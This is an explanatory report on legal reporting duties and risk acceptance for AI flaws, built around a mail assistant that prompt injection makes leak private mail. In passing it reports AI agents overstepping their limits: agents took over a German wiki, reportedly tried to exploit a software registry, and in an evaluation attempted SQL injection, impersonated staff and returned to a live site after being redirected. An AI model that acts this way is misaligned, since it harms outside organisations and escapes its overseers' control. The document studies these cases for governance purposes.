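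Another question is which models took part. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, responds that another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. This is a strong point because the exemption covers only testing before release, but it doesn't settle how much a released model has to contribute before its provider must report.

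The last part is the outcome, and none of the Act's four clearly fits the break-in, although it might count as harm to property or a breach of data protection duties, depending on what the agents took or damaged. The Code fits much better because its five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI has signed the Code, so reporting was the safer choice whatever the Act required.

#### Two less serious incidents

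In another incident, thousands of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki in May 2026 and used it as a message board. The incident became public in September. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The two accounts conflict, and the Commission hasn't published the report.

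If OpenAI did file a serious incident report, it may not have had to. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds that none of the four outcomes clearly applies, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and what happened to a dormant wiki hardly counts as serious property damage. Neither the Commission nor OpenAI has said when the report arrived or which provision it was filed under. TNW adds that the Code has no obvious deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without causing measurable harm.

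Euractiv also found that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

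The Commission is now testing how far its powers extend. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) noted that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. By late November, the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). That it had to ask how many there were suggests that it doesn't receive a report of every such incident.

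### Should developers have to report near misses?

A near miss is an event in which a safeguard fails but nobody is harmed, either by luck or because another safeguard works. For example, it is a near miss if the mail assistant drafts a reply that would leak a salary list but an employee stops it. The researcher's finding falls short of a near miss because no attack has happened. The four laws generally don't require reporting either, although California's deception category covers a few near misses.

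The main argument for reporting near misses is that they can warn others before serious harm occurs. Suppose 300 companies rent the same model, and 20 of them stop a leak like this one. Each changes its settings and tells no authority. Authorities receive the first report only after a twenty-first company's mail leaks, although a report of any earlier case could have served as a warning. The Commission says Article 73 is meant to detect risks early, which is difficult if reports start only after serious harm.

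Aviation offers a precedent. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use these reports to punish unintentional mistakes. The system works partly because NASA doesn't regulate pilots, whereas AI developers would report to the AI Office, which can fine them.

There is also little sign that the public will otherwise hear about near misses. GovAI points out that recent incidents became known through independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies' own disclosures, not through mandatory reporting systems. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes companies deciding how, when and what to report, and governments demanding change.

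Signatories of the Code already have to do much of the work of reporting near misses. Hennis notes that the Code mentions near misses three times, though the AI Act never does. Signatories have to consider them when they identify risks, when they decide whether to update a model's risk report, and when they judge whether the risks are still acceptable. A duty to report near misses would add the work of sending information that these developers should already have.

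One argument against requiring reports of near misses is that there would be too many. Assistants that read outside email may receive malicious instructions every day. If each blocked attempt counted as a near miss, authorities would receive far more reports than they could read, and the important ones would be hard to find. A&O Shearman already warns of reporting fatigue from overlapping duties to report serious incidents.

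Reporting near misses could also discourage companies from looking for them. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more than a careless one, so its record will look worse, and it might respond by keeping fewer logs. The assurance that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing helps, but a court or another regulator could still use the facts in it. A collection of near misses would also show attackers which safeguards are weak, a risk it shares with ENISA's store of exploited flaws.

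Some people think voluntary publication can serve the same purpose as legally required reporting. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an October 2026 test in which the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for answers that didn't exist. They attempted an SQL injection, impersonated Epoch's staff, and twice returned to the live site after Trajectory had redirected them to a copy. Nobody was harmed, and both organisations published detailed accounts although no regulator required them to.

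Neely concedes that two reports are limited evidence. The two organisations were also under unusual pressure to report, because each knew that the other would publish. The mail assistant's owner is under no such pressure, because only its own employees know about the draft that was nearly sent.

These objections apply most strongly to a broad reporting duty. A narrower duty could cover only failures of specific safeguards involving the most capable models, such as an agent leaving its test environment or accessing an outside company's systems without permission. Developers could report these failures confidentially every few months, and immediately if another organisation had to act. This duty would have covered the German wiki incident if the agents had no permission to use the wiki, and the tests on Epoch's website if it extended to evaluation firms. It would not cover the mail assistant's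 flaw, which fits the rules for vulnerabilities better than those for incidents.

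## What other reporting duties can the same flaw set off?

An attack on an AI system can also trigger reporting duties under laws that aren't specific to AI. For most companies, these laws matter more than the AI laws because they already apply and cover common events such as the theft of customer data. Four of them show how much the rules differ.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers the report | First deadline | Recipient |
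|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | The organisation that decides why and how to use the data | A personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware | Data protection authority |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | A significant incident | 24 hours after becoming aware | National CSIRT or another national authority |
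| DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware | Financial supervisor |
| US securities rules | Listed companies | A material cybersecurity incident | 4 business days after deciding that it is material, for companies that file as US companies | The public, through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |

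These thresholds depend on what happened and who was harmed, and none refers to a CVSS score. A CVSS base score describes what an attacker could do.

### Personal data breaches

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. This can happen without an attacker. If the mail assistant sends a salary list to the wrong Smith by mistake, that can be a breach even though there is nothing to score with CVSS.

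The organisation has to report the breach unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The theft of a strongly encrypted file might be exempt if the thief doesn't have the key. The organisation must record every breach internally, including those it decides not to report, so that the authority can check its reasoning.

The threshold for telling the people concerned is higher. The organisation must tell them without undue delay if the risk to them is high, for example because a criminal could use the stolen data to open accounts in their names.

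The 72 hours start when the organisation becomes aware of the breach. According to guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain of the breach after a brief investigation. The same test applies under the Cyber Resilience Act. If the organisation doesn't have all the facts within 72 hours, it can send them in stages. If it reports late, it has to explain why.

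When a supplier handles data on a customer's behalf, the GDPR calls the customer the controller and the supplier the processor. A processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller without undue delay, and the controller reports to the authority. The Board generally considers the controller aware once the processor has told it, so a slow supplier delays the customer's deadline while the attacker already has the stolen data. Contracts often give the supplier a fixed time limit for telling the customer, such as 24 hours.

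### Significant and major incidents

NIS2 is a directive, so each EU country puts it into effect through its own law. It covers sectors such as energy, health, transport and digital infrastructure. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption to the organisation's services, financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others.

For cloud companies and some other digital businesses, a Commission regulation from 2024 makes this more precise. An incident at a cloud provider is significant if, for instance, any of these is true:

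- the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes
- the direct financial loss exceeds €500,000 or 5% of the provider's annual turnover, whichever is lower
- a suspected malicious act has compromised the confidentiality of customers' data.

The last criterion has no minimum number of customers or files. One stolen mailbox could be enough.

The provider sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report within one month of that notification.

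Banks report under DORA instead of NIS2. DORA has applied since January 2025, and its detailed rules define a major incident in two steps. The incident must affect critical services, and it must then meet one of two further tests. One is a successful, malicious and unauthorised access to the firm's systems that may lead to data losses. The other is that the incident crosses at least two of the remaining thresholds, which include:

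- more than 100,000 affected clients, or more than 10% of the clients who use the service
- a duration of more than 24 hours, or more than two hours' downtime for a service that supports a critical function
- effects in two or more EU countries
- costs and losses above €100,000.

Prompt injection fits the first test awkwardly because the stranger never enters the bank's systems. The assistant, which is authorised to read the mailbox, reads it for them. The access still seems unauthorised, since the stranger obtained mail they had no right to see. A bank could argue otherwise, but that often won't change the result, because a theft that affects clients in two countries and costs more than €100,000 crosses two thresholds anyway. Malicious access counts by itself as affecting critical services. If there was no such access, the bank would also have to consider whether the assistant supports an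 important function or a regulated service such as lending, because a leak alone isn't enough.

### US listed companies and CIRCIA

Under rules the SEC adopted in 2023, a US listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The US Attorney General can allow a delay if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

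A European company with US-listed shares usually doesn't face the four-day deadline, because the SEC treats most such companies as foreign private issuers, which use Form 6-K. They must promptly give the SEC any material information about an incident that they disclose or publicise in another country, to a stock exchange or to their shareholders. For a company that is also listed in the EU, the EU's market abuse law is often more pressing, because it requires the company to publish inside information as soon as possible.

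Materiality depends on the company's size and business. The loss of 40,000 customers' records might be decisive for a small lender but unimportant to investors in a bank with ten million customers, although the affected customers suffer equally in both cases.

Another US reporting duty has not yet taken effect. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires CISA to write reporting rules for critical infrastructure. CISA proposed the rules in April 2024 (CISA, 2024) but missed an October 2025 deadline to finish them. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Once the rule takes effect, the organisations it covers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred,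 and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

Until then, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, Mascellino notes, though CISA encourages everyone else to do so. Many commenters on the proposal wanted it to cover fewer organisations and match other federal rules more closely. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

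### An attack on a bank

Suppose the company in the running example, which is based in the EU and has 200 employees, now sells its mail assistant as a cloud service. One of its customers is a European bank with shares listed in the EU and New York. The bank's mortgage advisers use the assistant, and a stranger's emails have made it send out the loan files of 40,000 of the bank's customers in two EU countries.

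The company is the assistant's provider and, under the GDPR, the processor. The bank is the deployer and the controller. The table shows the deadline for each report where the law sets one.

| Time | Who does what | What they need to know by then |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The company notices strange outgoing messages and investigates | Nothing yet, because this is only a suspicion |
| Monday, 14:00 | The company confirms the theft, which starts its NIS2 deadlines | That a stranger's email caused the assistant to send out the bank's mail |
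| Monday, 16:00 | **The company tells the bank** (GDPR), which starts the bank's deadlines | Which mailboxes leaked, and roughly what was in them |
| Monday, 18:00 | The bank classifies the incident as major | Which of DORA's criteria the incident meets |
| Monday, 22:00 | **The bank sends an initial notification to its financial supervisor** (DORA) | When and how it learned of the incident, what happened and which countries it affects |
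| Tuesday, 14:00 | **The company sends an early warning to its CSIRT** (NIS2) | Whether it suspects a malicious act, and whether other countries could be affected |
| Wednesday | **The bank tells the affected customers** (GDPR and DORA) | What happened, the likely consequences and how customers can protect themselves |
| Wednesday | **If the theft is material, the bank informs investors and the SEC** | How the theft affects the bank's business and finances |
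| Thursday, 14:00 | **The company sends an incident notification to its CSIRT** (NIS2) | A first assessment of severity and impact, and any traces of the attacker |
| Thursday, 16:00 | **The bank notifies the data protection authority** (GDPR) | Roughly how many people and records are involved, the likely consequences and the measures taken |
| Thursday, 22:00 | **The bank sends an intermediate report to its supervisor** (DORA) | The impact so far, and progress towards recovery |
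| One month after Thursday's notification | **The company sends a final report to its CSIRT** (NIS2) | The probable root cause, the full impact and the safeguards in place |
| One month after the latest intermediate report | **The bank sends a final report to its supervisor** (DORA) | The root cause, and the actual costs and losses |

That makes seven reports to three kinds of authority within about five weeks, besides the notices to customers and investors. If the European Central Bank supervises the bank directly, the national authority that receives the DORA reports passes them on to the ECB.

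The Wednesday entries have no fixed hour. The bank must warn customers without undue delay, and here it takes two days to work out whose files the stranger has. In this example, the bank also decides on Wednesday that the theft is material and publishes an announcement, which it then sends to the SEC on Form 6-K. If the bank filed as a US company, its Form 8-K would be due the following Tuesday.

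The bank must send Monday's notification without waiting for the facts it will need on Thursday. DORA allows estimates in the initial notification, and the bank corrects them later. The bank can also pay the company to file its DORA reports, but it remains responsible for them.

Because the company and the bank report separately, their accounts may conflict. One might count stolen emails while the other counts customers, or they might give different times for the first leak. A shared log of events, with a note of who established each fact and when, makes such differences easier to explain.

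Different facts could change which reports are required. If the assistant also came as an app that the bank's staff install, the company would have to consider the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour warning. The AI Act requires no further report here because a mail assistant isn't a high-risk system. If the company had only 20 employees and a small turnover, NIS2 generally wouldn't apply to it, so it wouldn't have to send the three reports to the CSIRT, but the bank's duties would stay the same.

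### If nobody had used the flaw

Now change one fact. A researcher found the flaw using a test mailbox, and the logs show that nobody else has used it.

| Report | Customer data stolen | Researcher's finding only |
|---|---|---|
| Company to bank | Required by the GDPR | May be required by NIS2 or the contract |
| Company to CSIRT | Three reports | Voluntary |
| Bank to financial supervisor | Three reports | Voluntary |
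| Bank to data protection authority | Required | None |
| Bank to customers | Required | None, unless customers can do something to protect themselves |
| Bank to investors and the SEC | Required if material | No incident report |

The flaw's CVSS score is 8.7 in both columns, but one column has no mandatory reports to an authority because no one has disclosed any data or disrupted a service.

A flaw that nobody has used is not an incident under NIS2, which defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services. An incident is significant even if it is only "capable of" causing severe harm, but this test applies only once an incident has occurred.

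Some weaker duties remain. Under NIS2, the company may have to tell customers how to protect themselves against a significant cyber threat, meaning one that could cause considerable damage. A flaw that lets any stranger extract the contents of a bank's mailboxes plausibly counts as one, so the company should tell the bank to switch off automatic sending. Under DORA, the bank must record significant cyber threats, and it may report them to its supervisor if it thinks they matter to clients or other firms.

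If the researcher tested the attack on a real adviser's mailbox and received customers' loan files, the bank may have a personal data breach to report. This holds even if the researcher meant well, because the GDPR's reporting duty, unlike the Cyber Resilience Act's, does not depend on a malicious actor. The researcher's promise to delete the files could make a risk to customers unlikely, if the bank has good reason to trust it.

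A finding that nobody exploited the flaw is only as reliable as the logs behind it. If the company keeps logs for 30 days and the flaw is six months old, the bank can't tell from them whether anyone exploited it in the first five months. The bank doesn't have to report a breach merely because it can't rule one out, but it should record what it checked. If evidence of an older theft turns up later, the reporting deadlines start then.

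### Proposals to merge the reports

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point where organisations could file incident reports under several EU laws, with the slogan "report once, share many". According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it would cover the GDPR, NIS2, DORA, the Cyber Resilience Act, and the rules on critical entities and electronic identification.

The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a name the Commission used for two proposals. One amended the AI Act in July 2026. The other, which covers data protection and incident reporting, is still under negotiation.

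The second proposal would also change the GDPR's reporting rule. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* explains that organisations would have 96 hours to report a breach to the authority, and would have to report only breaches that pose a high risk to people. That is roughly the GDPR's threshold for telling customers, so a breach serious enough to report to the authority would normally be serious enough to tell customers about.

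EU governments agreed their negotiating position in the Council on 21 October 2026. They support the 96-hour deadline, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), but rejected the single EU portal. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want each country to have its own entry point, with provisions for incidents that cross borders. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that the EU would run only an information point.

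In written comments to the Council of the EU, Denmark said it would have preferred a stronger mandate for simplification. The same document contains the opposite concern, that a stricter definition of the national entry point could exclude national systems that already serve the purpose.

None of this is law yet, so the 72-hour limit still applies. Negotiations can start only after the European Parliament agrees its own position, and its members have tabled many amendments. The privacy group noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 of them on data protection and online privacy.

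The changes would help the bank less than they might seem to. Its GDPR deadline would move from Thursday at 16:00 to Friday at 16:00, but unless the other deadlines moved too, its intermediate DORA report would still be due on Thursday night and would need many of the same facts. With national entry points, the company and the bank would also have to report through different portals if they were in different countries.

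The higher GDPR threshold would affect small breaches more than large ones. The bank would still have to report 40,000 stolen loan files, but it probably wouldn't have to report that the assistant sent one harmless letter to the wrong customer. Authorities would have fewer trivial reports to read, but they might overlook a problem that many companies share, as they might when near misses go unreported.

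A shared portal could save an organisation from entering the same facts several times. A portal alone would not align the definitions, so the bank would still have to decide separately whether the theft posed a risk to people, counted as a major incident for its supervisor, and was important to investors.

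## Who may accept a risk, and what must the decision record?

Reporting a flaw doesn't settle whether to fix it or accept the risk. An accepted flaw stays open to attackers, just as a neglected one does. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), an international standard better known as ISO/IEC 27005, defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". Leaving a flaw in a backlog for a year because nobody looked at it doesn't meet that definition. Neither does a cloud provider labeling a flaw as accepted because FedRAMP's 192 days have run out, unless somebody has also weighed the risk.

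Accepting a risk can be reasonable. *Managing information risk*, guidance on the UK government's website, points out that organisations can't develop without taking risks. The company could remove the mail assistant's flaw by switching the assistant off, but it would lose the benefits it bought the assistant for.

### Appetite, tolerance and ownership

Risk appetite is the amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to take. The board usually states it in broad terms. The mail assistant's owner might be willing to risk leaking routine correspondence in return for faster replies, but not employees' medical records.

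Sources define risk tolerance differently. NIST's AI guidance describes it as an organisation's readiness to bear a risk to achieve its objectives, which is close to risk appetite. Under DORA, it is a level that a financial firm sets in line with its appetite and compares its risks against. The DORA meaning is more useful here. Suppose the company's board limits any internal tool to an expected loss of €25,000 a year and a worst credible loss of €500,000 from a single event.

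ISO/IEC defines a risk owner as a person or entity with "the accountability and authority to manage a risk". The engineer who built the mail assistant may understand the flaw best but can't switch the assistant off if other departments object. The head of security can advise, but if security signs the acceptance, the departments that benefit from the assistant have no reason to care about the risk. The chief operating officer is a better choice because they run those departments and can switch the assistant off.

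### What the standards and rules require

ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard on risk management, lists "retaining the risk by informed decision" as one way of treating a risk (ISO, 2018). An organisation following the standard first chooses and carries out its safeguards, then checks how well they work, and only then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the organisation treats the risk further.

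ISO also recommends setting the criteria for acceptable risk at the start of the assessment. A company that sets its tolerance after seeing the estimate can always set it high enough to accept the risk.

ISO/IEC 27005 applies this to information security. According to *ISO/IEC 27005:2022 Main Changes and Implications*, by the training and certification company PECB, the 2022 edition made risk acceptance a decision within risk treatment rather than a separate stage. Risk owners approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. Following ISO/IEC 27005 is voluntary, but a company that wants certification under the related ISO/IEC 27001 must get its risk owners' approval.

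US federal agencies have a stricter rule about who decides. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, a senior "authorizing official" decides whether the risk of running a system is acceptable. An agency's head can give this role to someone lower in the agency, but whoever holds it can't delegate the decision to accept the risk, though a representative may report it. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the chief information officer is the authorizing official.

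The rule makes one identifiable person accountable, but that person may not know everything relevant to the decision. In an earlier draft, NIST warned that some officials had "narrow or localized perspectives" and didn't fully understand the risks they were accepting. The current framework has these officials consult the agency's senior risk official before accepting a risk.

The authorizing official accepts the risk of the whole system, not of each flaw. The decision includes conditions that the official must keep checking, and it normally has an end date. An agency can drop the end date if its monitoring is good enough, but the official must then reconsider the risk at set intervals.

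DORA's technical standards, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), are the most specific about records. A financial firm must:

- assign responsibility for accepting residual risks that exceed its tolerance
- keep an inventory of the residual risks it has accepted, with a justification for each
- review them at least once a year, checking whether the risk has changed, which further safeguards are available and whether the original reasons still hold.

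So under DORA, a firm can exceed its tolerance if the right person accepts the excess. The firm must also set deadlines for installing patches and have a procedure for escalating those it will miss, which should stop a missed deadline from becoming a tacit acceptance of the risk. These rules would bind the bank that uses the mail assistant, but not an ordinary company that uses one internally.

None of these texts was written for AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) was, though it is voluntary and under revision. It calls for developers to document the residual risks to organisations that acquire an AI system and to its end users. For example, if the company sold its mail assistant, a customer would need to know that the approval step keeps leaks rare, or they might turn that step off to save time.

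Taken together, these texts suggest six conditions for a sound acceptance.

| Condition | Main basis | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| An owner with authority over the loss | ISO/IEC, NIST | The person who signs loses nothing if the decision is bad, and can't switch the system off |
| A stated reason | DORA | A later reviewer can't tell whether the reason still holds, so renewal becomes automatic |
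| Compensating controls, meaning safeguards used in place of the usual fix | NIST's conditions | Somebody removes a safeguard without knowing that the decision depended on it |
| An expiry date | NIST; DORA requires a yearly review | A temporary compromise becomes permanent |
| Events that reopen the decision | Monitoring duties in NIST's framework and DORA | The provider replaces the model in the second month, and the company relies on old tests until the record expires |
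| Disclosure to those affected | ISO and NIST's AI framework | People can't protect themselves from a risk they don't know about |

The expiry date and the reopening events catch different kinds of change. A yearly review might catch most of what matters for a conventional server that changes twice a year. A rented model can change overnight, so the list of events is more important for an AI system. The date is still useful because it catches slow changes that trigger no alarm, such as employees gradually paying less attention to the drafts they approve.

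### A record for the mail assistant

Suppose the company keeps the assistant but requires an employee to approve every reply to an outsider. The table compares a record that a reviewer could approve with one that a reviewer should refuse. All the figures are invented.

| | Record to approve | Record to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding** | A stranger's email can make the assistant draft a reply that contains private mail. CVSS 4.0 score before safeguards: 8.7 | Prompt injection, High |
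| **Scope** | 200 mailboxes, with the model release and settings used in the tests | Mail assistant |
| **Safeguards** | An employee approves every reply to an outsider. The assistant can search only the past week's mail when it handles outside messages | Filter blocks 95% of attacks |
| **Likelihood** | About 100 malicious emails a year (a guess). In tests, 20 of 400 produced a leaking draft (5%), and employees approved 4 of 100 planted drafts (4%). Expected leaks: 0.2 a year | Low |
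| **Loss to the company** | About €20,000 per leak, so €4,000 a year. Worst credible case: €300,000. Both are within tolerance | Minimal |
| **Harm to others** | About five people per leak, at €2,000 each, so €2,000 a year | None identified |
| **Reason** | Stopping all replies to outsiders would remove the leak but cost €40,000 a year in staff time | No fix exists, because all language models have this problem |
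| **Legal check** | Counsel found no rule that requires a fix. The company will assess any leak under the GDPR | Not applicable |
| **Disclosure** | The company has told its employees and the model's provider. Its contact page says that an AI tool reads incoming mail, and gives an address that the tool can't read | Security team informed |
| **Accepted by** | Chief operating officer, 7 December 2026 | IT department |
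| **Expires** | 7 June 2027 | Review as needed |
| **Reopens if** | The model or the assistant's tools change, any mail leaks, more than 36 malicious emails arrive in three months, or a better safeguard becomes available | |

The expected number of leaks is 100 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2 a year. If the emails succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. The chance is about 10% over the six months of the record and 45% over three years. Someone who renews the record five times without thinking therefore accepts a much larger risk than the chief operating officer did.

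The estimate is rough because there were so few tests. The true rates could plausibly be as high as 8% for leaking drafts and 10% for careless approvals. The company would then expect 0.8 leaks and a loss of €16,000 a year, which is still within its tolerance of €25,000. The number of malicious emails that will arrive is the least certain figure, so the record includes a limit of 36 in three months. At that pace, even the pessimistic rates give an expected loss of about €23,000 a year, so the company would reopen the decision before it had clearly exceeded its tolerance. An attacker who learned what kind of draft employees approve could still write a more effective email than any used in the tests.

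The €40,000 is the value of the staff time saved. The assistant's drafts save about two minutes on each of 30,000 replies a year, or 1,000 hours in total, valued at €40 an hour.

The record that should be refused is more careless than it looks. It claims that no fix exists, but even if the model can't be fixed, the company can change the product so that the assistant doesn't answer strangers. And a filter that blocks 95% of attacks will almost certainly let through at least one out of 100 malicious emails.

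Rough numbers are better than "low" or "minimal" because later events can show that the numbers were wrong. If three malicious drafts reach employees in one month, the figures in the good record would look too optimistic and the company could correct them. A record signed by "the IT department" also identifies no one who can be asked, if mail leaks, what they knew when they accepted the risk.

Agencies should be able to use the evaluation dates in FedRAMP's new reports to work out how long cloud providers leave accepted flaws open. A company can track the same figure for its own accepted flaws. An acceptance on its fourth renewal deserves closer review than a new one, especially if the stated reason was that a fix would arrive soon.

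### Accepting a risk that other people bear

The chief operating officer can reasonably risk the company's money. But the mailbox also contains a job applicant's CV, a customer's complaint and a colleague's sick note. If these leak, the people harmed will be ones who didn't sign the record and who gain little or nothing from the assistant.

The standards allow this problem. ISO/IEC defines risk by its effect on objectives, and risk appetite by the risk an organisation is willing to take, so a company could follow both definitions and count only its own losses. ISO says the reasons for a decision should go beyond economics and take account of stakeholders' views. But under ISO/IEC 27005, consultation is "an input to decision making, not joint decision making", so the people consulted can object but can't veto the decision. NIST goes further by requiring the authorizing official to consider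 harm to individuals and other organisations, although the official still decides alone.

Consent can justify exposing a business customer to the risk if the customer has read the record and could buy another product. It works less well for employees, who can hardly refuse to use the company's mail system, and not at all for the applicant, who has never heard of the assistant. The company could make employees' consent more meaningful by letting them exclude their mailboxes, and it could deny the assistant access to the recruitment mailbox.

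Disclosure requires less of people than consent, and it can still help them. An applicant who knows that an AI tool reads incoming mail can send a medical certificate to the other address. People often worry that disclosure also helps attackers. The European Commission expects financial firms to have procedures for telling clients, counterparties and the public about vulnerabilities, and to consider how severe the flaw is, whom it could affect and whether a fix is ready. The notice on the company's contact page follows the same reasoning by telling people what to avoid without explaining how the attack works. But few people read such notices, and a notice doesn't help a person whose details arrive in somebody else's email.

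The third reply doesn't depend on what people know or agree to. British health and safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a death in a mine, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A company can voluntarily apply that rule to leaked email, though it wasn't made for that purpose.

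Counting harm to other people can change the decision even when the risk is within tolerance. Suppose that in February a supplier offers a tool that holds any reply quoting a third person's mail until a second employee has checked it. The tool costs €2,500 a year and would halve the expected number of leaks. This would save the company €2,000 a year, which is less than the tool costs, but it would also spare other people €1,000 of harm a year. The total benefit is €3,000, so the company should buy the tool. Under the *Edwards* test, it should buy the tool even at a price somewhat above €3,000.

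Stopping all replies to outsiders is a closer call. It would cost €40,000 a year, nearly seven times the €6,000 of harm it would prevent. The court didn't say what ratio counts as grossly disproportionate, but this one probably does for routine correspondence. If the mailboxes held health records and the harm to each person came to €20,000, stopping replies would prevent €24,000 of harm a year. The cost would then be less than twice the benefit, and the company should probably stop the replies.

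So the answer depends heavily on the value the company puts on harm to other people, and the company has a reason to choose a low value. The chief operating officer shouldn't set that figure alone. The data protection officer or the employees' representatives could propose it, and the record should show who proposed it.

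## When does the law forbid leaving a known flaw in place?

Some laws limit which risks a company may accept, no matter who signs the record. The strictest is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which will ban manufacturers from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Its product rules start on 11 December 2027, fifteen months after its reporting rules. During those fifteen months, the Act requires manufacturers to report a flaw that attackers have used, but not to fix it.

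| Law | What it requires | Who must comply | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Security appropriate to the risk, taking cost into account | Organisations that handle personal data | Already applies |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for certain kinds of harm from defective products, including software | Mainly manufacturers | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No known exploitable vulnerabilities at launch, and remedies without delay afterwards | Manufacturers of connected devices and installed software | 11 December 2027 |
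| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | An acceptable residual risk, and resilience to attacks | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The GDPR is the only one of these laws that already applies to the owner of the internal mail assistant. It doesn't ban any particular flaw, and the owner may well comply by requiring an employee to approve replies to outsiders. US federal agencies and their cloud suppliers have separate deadlines for fixing exploited flaws.

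### What a manufacturer may not sell

Suppose again that the company sells the assistant as a program that customers install, so the Cyber Resilience Act applies. From December 2027, the company must not place the assistant on the market with a known exploitable vulnerability. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one with "the potential to be effectively used by an adversary under practical operational conditions". The ban applies even if no one has used the flaw in an attack, so it covers many flaws that the manufacturer would not have to report.

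It doesn't cover every flaw, though. In *FAQs on the CRA* (2026), European Commission staff explain that manufacturers should judge exploitability case by case, considering whether the product ever runs the vulnerable code, what access an attacker needs and whether existing safeguards already prevent the attack. In one example, an attacker could get past a smartphone's password check, but only by tampering with the phone's hardware, perhaps with a laser. The manufacturer may conclude that nobody could reasonably do this in practice.

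The mail assistant's flaw is clearly exploitable in its original form, because a stranger only has to send an email. It stops being exploitable if the company's code blocks all sending while the assistant handles outside mail, and data has no other way out.

The approval step is harder to classify. In the company's tests, which are invented for this example, each malicious email had a 0.2% chance of causing a leak, so an attacker would need to send about 350 for a 50% chance of at least one leak. The company could argue that employees would notice that many emails. An authority could reply that 350 emails cost almost nothing to send and needn't all go to the same person.

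The ban may not cover every assistant built on a language model, even if its literal wording seems to, because exploitability depends on the product. Language models are well known to have a weakness: they can follow instructions hidden in text. This could be exploitable in an assistant that sends mail by itself but have little effect on security in one that only sorts newsletters.

The Act doesn't define "known". A manufacturer that never looks for flaws probably can't rely on its ignorance, because the Act requires due diligence on components from other companies. That diligence can include checking public vulnerability databases.

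The ban applies at the moment the manufacturer places the product on the market. If someone discovers a flaw in a laptop that is already in a shop, the shop can still sell the laptop, though the manufacturer may have to provide an update as soon as the buyer switches it on. Orrick notes that a software version counts as placed on the market when the manufacturer first supplies it, and later downloads of the same version don't count again. So the company could apparently keep offering a version that had no known flaws at launch, even after the researcher's email, but it would then have a separate duty to deal with the flaw.

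### Fixing flaws after the sale

That duty lasts for the product's support period, which must reflect how long people are likely to use the product. The minimum is five years, unless they are likely to use it for less time. During this period, the manufacturer must "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", in relation to the risks they pose, but the Act doesn't set a deadline in days.

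Nor does it require a patch for every flaw. The Commission's staff give three examples:

| Product | Flaw | Risk | What the manufacturer may have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
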